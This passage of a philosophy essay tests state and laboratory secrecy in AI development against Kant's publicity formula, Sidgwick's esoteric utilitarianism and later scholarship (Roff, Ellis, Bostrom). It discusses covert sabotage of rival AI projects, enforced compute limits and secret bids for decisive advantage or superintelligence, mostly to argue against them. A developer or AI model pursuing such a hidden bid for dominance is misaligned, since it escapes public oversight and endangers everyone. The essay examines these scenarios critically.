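- Allen Wood thinks a policy needs publicity when it already harmonizes with everyone's ends and must be disclosed to win people's support. The posters in Nantes sought submission, so they wouldn't qualify.
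- Jüri Lipping treats publicity as the idea that holds Kant's scattered political writings together. A reader who follows him would presumably interpret the formula in light of Kant's republicanism, which leaves little room for terror.
- Gary Banham gives the formula the largest role. He argued that the negative one can't secure justice between states, because superior power escapes it, and that only the affirmative one could ground a true public law among them.

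Banham identifies a real gap, but he expects a lot from a principle for which Kant gives no examples. Novak says it is unclear how anyone would carry out the positive test. Zöller's more cautious reading, which offers no guarantee in each case, at least allows for a case like Nantes.

### Three maxims for a saboteur

The first case is a government that acts on the maxim "we secretly disable a rival's AI project when it may soon surpass ours, so that it can't dominate us". If the government announced this, the rival would protect its project, hide it or strike first. The rival would have good grounds for resisting, since the maxim also covers projects that threaten nobody. Covert sabotage of this kind therefore fails the test, as Kant's own example would suggest.

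The government might limit the maxim to projects that actually aim at permanent dominance. A rival with such a project would then have no better objection than a burglar has to a surprise arrest. Everyone else could still object that the government alone decides, in secret, which projects qualify.

It helps only partly if a state publishes its rule for sabotage but hides each operation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out. But a state that can't identify its attacker can't show that the attacker made a mistake or broke its published rule, and may blame a third country. Drug testers in sport also don't announce their visits, but the athlete knows afterwards who tested her and can contest the result.

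An openly announced threat is harder to judge than a secret plot. Its maxim might be "we will disable any rival project that could overpower us, while we continue with our own". Announcing this doesn't defeat its purpose, because the threat needs publicity to work. It may still fail if rivals are strong enough to respond by arming or striking first. A government powerful enough to ignore its rivals passes the negative test, but Kant says that passing doesn't prove a maxim just. The affirmative formula doesn't justify the threat either, because the threat works through fear and gives rivals a new reason for distrust. Rivals would also notice that the government forbids them what it allows itself. If the threat succeeded, it could be another way of seeking a decisive advantage.

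The objection is much weaker if the threatening state accepts the same limits. Suppose several states adopt the maxim "we all keep our AI projects below a published limit, let the others check, and accept that they may disable any project of ours that crosses it". Each state gives up its bid because it can see that the others have given up theirs. This maxim does need publicity to remove distrust, so it is much closer to what Kant seems to have meant. It also resembles the more stable versions of MAIM, in which Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspection to gradually supplement spying and unilateral sabotage.

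The affirmative formula supports the shared limit and the inspections more clearly than it supports the threat used to enforce them. Kant does allow force against someone who violates another's freedom, and a state that agreed to a penalty can hardly claim to be surprised by it. But he also says that the compact between states must not rest on laws of compulsion, and he wanted a free association. He would probably have been uneasy about a treaty that members enforced by attacking one another's data centers, even if they tried milder measures first.

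States that never signed an agreement have a stronger complaint. MIRI recalls an earlier proposal in which signatories would be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter" in a country that had not signed. If that country was building something that could kill everyone, it would have little reason to object to the limit itself. But it could reasonably object if the signatories had set the limit just above their own capacity, or if they refused to show their evidence before attacking. An announced threat tied to shared limits can therefore pass the publicity test, provided that the limits are open to every state on equal terms and that someone other than the attacker judges whether a project has crossed them.

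## Whether the test binds a state whose rivals conceal their plans

A government might accept Kant's view of secrecy and still refuse to apply his test to foreign policy. If it gives up every plan it couldn't announce and its rival gives up none, the rival has more ways to win. In AI the loss could be permanent, because the honest state could not catch up with a rival that had secretly gained a decisive advantage.

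Rivals have reasons to hide things. According to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), states may want to conceal the tasks, data, models and evaluation standards involved in their use of AI for diplomatic, intelligence and security work. Each state may be acting sensibly, but together they speed up the AI race and erode trust.

### What one-sided openness costs

Those who raise this objection often exaggerate what Kant asks for. Even when its rivals are dishonest, an honest state can guard its model weights and data centers, and it can keep quiet about how many chips it owns if it has made no promise about this.

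A state can also make its openness conditional. It can safely publish the maxim "We keep our computing capacity secret until our rivals let us check theirs, and then we open ours," since rivals learn from it only how to get the information. Kant's theory of right supports this kind of reciprocity. In *The Science of Right*, he says people are born equal, meaning that others may not bind a person to more than he can bind them to in return. He is writing about individuals, but he also treats states as moral persons.

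The test disadvantages a state mainly by ruling out plans such as covert sabotage or a concealed bid for dominance. To use invented numbers, suppose a state has a 50% chance of escaping domination if it uses only plans it could announce, and a 65% chance if it also sabotages its rival in secret. Following the test then lowers its chance by 15 percentage points, which is a serious loss but far from certain defeat.

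*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption that a nation must win the AI race or lose everything. Unrestrained development also threatens the winner, at first through misinformation and cyberattacks and later through AI that nobody fully controls. The paper is about deregulation, but people also use this assumption to defend secrecy. Still, a state that gives up 15 points of safety can reasonably ask whether Kant's test applies to it.

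### Kant's own condition

Kant says we can speak of international law only where some lawful condition already exists between states, because public law is the announcement of a general will that assigns each state its rights. For this condition he proposes a free federation, which needs no common government and whose only purpose is to keep the peace and secure its members' freedom. He hopes that one powerful and enlightened people will form a republic, that other states will join it in a federation, and that the federation will gradually spread.

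Without a federation, states have only what Kant calls private right. They can make claims against one another, but each judges its own case and keeps what it is strong enough to hold. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* quotes his remark that, until states form a universal union, all the right of nations is "merely provisory".

The political scientist Heather Roff thinks states are still in this condition. In "Provisional Publicity", her chapter in Brown and Telegdi-Csetri's *Kant's Cosmopolitics* (2019), she points out that the international system has no legislature or executive, and that its courts can't reliably enforce their judgments. Roff accepts that Kant's federation couldn't compel its members either, and treats it as a substitute that gives them enough assurance to be open with one another.

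The United States and China both belong to the United Nations and have agreed to talk about superintelligence. They have a lawful relation of a sort, but it hardly covers AI, since neither has promised the other anything about what it will build.

### If the test lapses

One answer is that the publicity test doesn't apply between a state and rivals that conceal their plans. Roff quotes the Kant scholar Susan Meld Shell's conclusion that the formula applies only among members of an "enduring free federation of republics". In *Kant on Just War and 'Unjust Enemies'* (Shell, 2005), Shell argues that Kant was less averse to force, including preemptive war, than people usually think. She quotes a passage in which Kant says nobody has to respect another's possessions without "symmetrical assurance" that the other will do the same, or wait to learn from bad experience that the other won't.

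In *Commentary on Susan Meld Shell's 'Kant on Just War and "Unjust Enemies"'* (2011), the historian Georg Cavallar objects that Shell turns Kant into a kind of realist, someone who thinks power matters more than law between states. He also objects that she portrays Kant as prejudiced against illiberal regimes.

Even if the formula lapses, Kant's ban on assassination still applies, because he wrote it for states already at war. Shell says that Kant's limits on war depend on the possibility of future trust. By the same reasoning, a state may not send saboteurs abroad disguised as AI safety inspectors. The trick might work once, but other governments would then turn real inspectors away for years.

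A state also can't excuse itself by pointing to a lawless condition that it helps to maintain. Kant says people who want to remain in such a condition do wrong in the highest degree, even if they do one another no injustice by fighting. A government that refuses every offer of an AI agreement therefore has a weak excuse if it says that no agreement binds it.

### If the test binds everywhere

Gary Banham took the opposite view. According to Roff, he argued that nobody can claim a right purely in secret, because to claim just treatment is to claim treatment that others can see is just. On this view, publicity must apply even where rights are provisional, or we could doubt that they are rights at all.

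Roff thinks Banham's view is too strict. As she reads it, every state ought to publicize its maxims and must not act on any maxim it can't publicize without inviting attack. She compares this to demanding suicide of a small country beside a menacing power, because the country would have to either announce that it meant to strike first and be destroyed, or wait and perhaps be destroyed later.

Her objection is weaker than it looks because she treats the principle as a duty to publish. Kant's formula doesn't require anyone to publish a maxim, so the small country can hide its air defenses and still comply. The principle does forbid it to plan a secret first strike, and the country could lose its independence by complying.

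The strict view also burdens the wrong states, because the negative formula mainly restrains weak states, which have something to fear from disclosure. In *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* (2009), Banham takes the fact that strong states escape this restraint as a sign that no rightful condition exists.

A strict Kantian can soften this with Kant's discussion of necessity. Kant imagines a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing another off a plank. The threat of later execution is less frightening than drowning now, so no law could deter him, and a court shouldn't punish him. But Kant denies that necessity can make a wrong lawful. A state that secretly wrecked a harmless neighbor's project in order to survive might likewise deserve no punishment and still have wronged its neighbor. This explains how to judge the state afterwards but gives it little help in deciding what to do.

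### If the test binds provisionally

The political theorist Elisabeth Ellis looks for a position between these two in Kant's idea of provisional right, which applies where there is no authority that everyone accepts. *Kant's Politics* (Ellis 2005) applies the idea to existing institutions and practices that are consistent with the possibility of progress. *Citizenship and Property Rights* (Ellis 2006) gives its general formula as "always leave open the possibility of entering into a rightful condition". Ellis denies that provisional right temporarily permits wrongdoing.

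Applied to AI, the formula rules out secrets that would prevent a fair agreement later. A state that won't say how many chips it owns can still let inspectors count them next year. If it destroys its purchase records, inspectors may never be able to work out what it had. A bid for permanent dominance fails most clearly, because it is meant to leave other states with nothing to negotiate about.

Roff criticizes Ellis's version as too vague to establish what anyone must disclose, and tries to settle who owes openness to whom. She thinks the duty depends on what institutions exist and on whether a state can fulfill it. Members of a federation owe one another openness because each has given the others some assurance. A weak state facing a powerful one is temporarily exempt, and no state owes openness to an outsider that has given no assurance.

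Her exemption for weakness might excuse a small country, but it can't plausibly excuse both of the leading AI powers, the United States and China. Her exemption for lack of assurance would excuse both, and if both relied on it, neither would ever provide the assurance that could end the exemption. Ellis's formula is more useful because it restrains a state whatever its rival does. The state has to keep an agreement possible, for instance by keeping honest records and offering inspection on equal terms.

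Some Kant scholars think interpreters have stretched provisional right too far. Kant developed it to explain property and other acquired rights before a lawful state exists, and these critics deny that it can guide governments through messy politics. But Kant also applies the idea to the possessions of states, and the alternatives demand either too much of a threatened state or hardly anything.

### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

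Henry Sidgwick's defense of secrecy doesn't depend on lawlessness between states. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by their effects on everyone's happiness, and publicity can change those effects. In *The Methods of Ethics* he argues that an act may be right in secret even if it would be wrong to do or recommend it openly, and that it may be right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others.

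Sidgwick then argues that if people generally believed secrecy could make an act right, they would misuse the idea, so that belief should also stay fairly secret. It might even be best, he adds, if most people rejected it. He thinks this is necessary only because society doesn't consist of enlightened utilitarians. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, ordinary people may lack the time for complicated moral calculations, misunderstand the exceptions, or distrust a theory that has so many.

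In the AI counterpart, a laboratory's leaders believe that superintelligence is coming and that a public debate would stop careful developers but not reckless ones. They build it in secret and intend to share the benefits with the whole world. If their predictions are correct, Sidgwick's argument could justify the project. It could also imply that they should condemn such projects in public, because otherwise a dozen less careful groups might start their own.

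John Rawls's publicity condition rules this out. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing principles of justice for their society, knowing that everyone will learn what they chose. They couldn't choose a principle that works only if most people have never heard of it. A utilitarian can answer that this condition comes from Rawls's idea of an agreement, so it has little force for someone who doesn't base morality on agreement.

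Brad Hooker's objection is harder for a utilitarian to dismiss, because he also judges morality by consequences. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he argues that the right rules are those that would do the most good if nearly everyone accepted them, which excludes any rule known only to an elite. He adds that deceiving people for their own good in this way would be wrong even if it produced more good overall. Here he is appealing to a conviction, though many people share it.

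Bernard Williams mocked the idea of a utilitarian elite as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Luban objects that Sidgwick goes further, because his elite also hides the fact that it has suppressed the doctrine. Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism". In the laboratory's case, outsiders who might find a mistake in the leaders' predictions don't know there are predictions to check.

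The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that Sidgwick could pass Kant's test with a maxim such as "any means are appropriate if they serve the utilitarian ideal", which doesn't mention secrecy. But that maxim doesn't specify the means or the people affected. The laboratory's full maxim is closer to "we deceive everyone about what we are building, because we think they would be wrong to stop us", and the people deceived have good reason to object to it.

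### Singer's defense, and the risk of a leak

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argue that if consequences determine what is right, some acts must be right only when nobody finds out. Most people are horrified by a surgeon who secretly kills one patient and uses the organs to save several others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that this horror may be worth encouraging because it makes surgeons trustworthy. They conclude that it therefore doesn't prove the killing would be wrong in the rare case where it did the most good.

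Their logic is sound if one accepts that only consequences matter, but their conditions are very hard for an AI project to meet. Let *G* be the good a project does if it stays secret, *L* the harm if it comes out, and *r* the chance of a leak. In this simple reconstruction, secrecy does more good than harm only when:

*r* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 90, because exposure would set off a panicked race, the chance of a leak has to be below 10%. Suppose 200 people know about the project, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing it. The chance that someone does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, so a staff of 200 would be too large even if it were very loyal. A project that relied on AI systems for most of its work could have a smaller staff, but its leaders would still have to estimate *G* correctly without outside critics.

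Brian Kogelmann's *Secret Government* (2021) makes a different case, that publicity can make government worse. Organized interests have the resources to watch legislators closely and punish them, while most citizens don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same worry about open votes in parliament, and notes that officials who expect outsiders to read their documents may avoid writing things down. These are good reasons to close some meetings, but they don't support Sidgwick's kind of secrecy, because a legislature can tell everyone that it votes by secret ballot and explain why.

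### Bostrom on openness in AI

Nick Bostrom applied this sort of weighing to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). OpenAI had been founded just over a year earlier with a promise to share its work widely, and many people assumed that openness was safer. Bostrom distinguished between openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

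Bostrom thought greater openness would mostly be beneficial in the short term. In the long term, he worried that sharing code and science, and possibly information about capabilities, would keep competitors close together as they approached advanced AI. A leader with a two-year lead can spend six months on safety and still win, but a leader with a one-month lead can't. In a model of AI races that he had published with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, knowing more about one another's capabilities could also make teams take more risks.

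Bostrom was much more favorable to openness about safety measures and goals. This agrees well with Kant, whose test concerns a project's purpose rather than its code, but their reasons differ. If Bostrom came to believe that hiding a project's goals would make the world safer, his argument would support hiding them, whereas Kant would still ask what right the developer had to hide them.

Later writers have mostly narrowed the question. In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They warned against copying the norms of computer security. Publishing a software flaw often leads to a quick repair, but society can't quickly fix its vulnerability to, for example, convincing fake video. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that the risks of openly releasing some highly capable models might soon outweigh the benefits, and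 that developers could pursue many of those benefits in other ways. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the welfare effects of releasing model weights when AI spreads unevenly. This matters to a state with a secretive rival because withholding weights may delay hospitals and small companies more than a well-funded spy agency.

Kokotajlo's change of mind about whether openness causes a race concerns Bostrom's forecast more than Bostrom's distinctions, since Kokotajlo would still protect model weights.

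### A rival's secret program

Suppose state A thinks there is a 70% chance that state B is secretly seeking decisive advantage and is a year ahead. No treaty between them covers AI. The table shows what each view would likely permit A to keep secret.

| What A wants to hide | The test lapses abroad | The test binds fully | The test binds provisionally | Sidgwick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its model weights and defenses | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if it does the most good |
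| The size of its program | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if A keeps records for later inspection | Allowed if it does the most good |
| The program's purpose, from its own legislature | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if it does the most good |
| Sabotage of B's program | Allowed unless it ruins later trust | Forbidden | Perhaps allowed if A is much weaker and agreement stays possible | Allowed if it does the most good |
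| Its own bid for permanent dominance | The test doesn't forbid it, but Kant's wider theory does | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if it does the most good |

On any of the Kantian views, B's secrecy doesn't excuse A for deceiving its own legislature. A's citizens already live under common laws, and they have done nothing to lose their claim to know what their government is for. On the provisional view, B's secrecy also doesn't excuse A for deceiving a third country that has offered it full inspection. A can't treat that country as a threat just because B behaves badly.

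Sabotage is the hardest case for the provisional view. Roff would exempt a weak state from announcing a preventive attack on a powerful one, but A has a large AI program, so it may not count as weak. There is also a 30% chance that B isn't seeking decisive advantage, in which case A would be attacking a project that threatened nobody. Even if A acted in secret as an exception, it would have to end the secrecy once the reason for it disappeared.

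Governments find it difficult to end a secret project when the threat that justified it has gone. Fear of a German atomic bomb was a main reason for starting the Manhattan Project. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because he thought its justification had gone, but the work and the secrecy continued.

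On the provisional view, A's best course is to announce that it has a program to keep any state, including A, from gaining permanent dominance. It would keep the technical details secret and offer to open its sites to inspectors once B opened its own. B would learn little that it didn't already suspect. If B refused the offer, that would be some evidence that it was seeking permanent dominance, though it might only be afraid of spies.

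This course may still fail. Under the provisional view, A should not make a bid of its own even if only a successful one could save it, and many governments would reject that advice. Sidgwick's view might permit the bid if A's victory really would be best for everyone. But officials in B can make the same argument about their own victory, and since both governments keep their reasoning secret, neither can show the other its mistakes.
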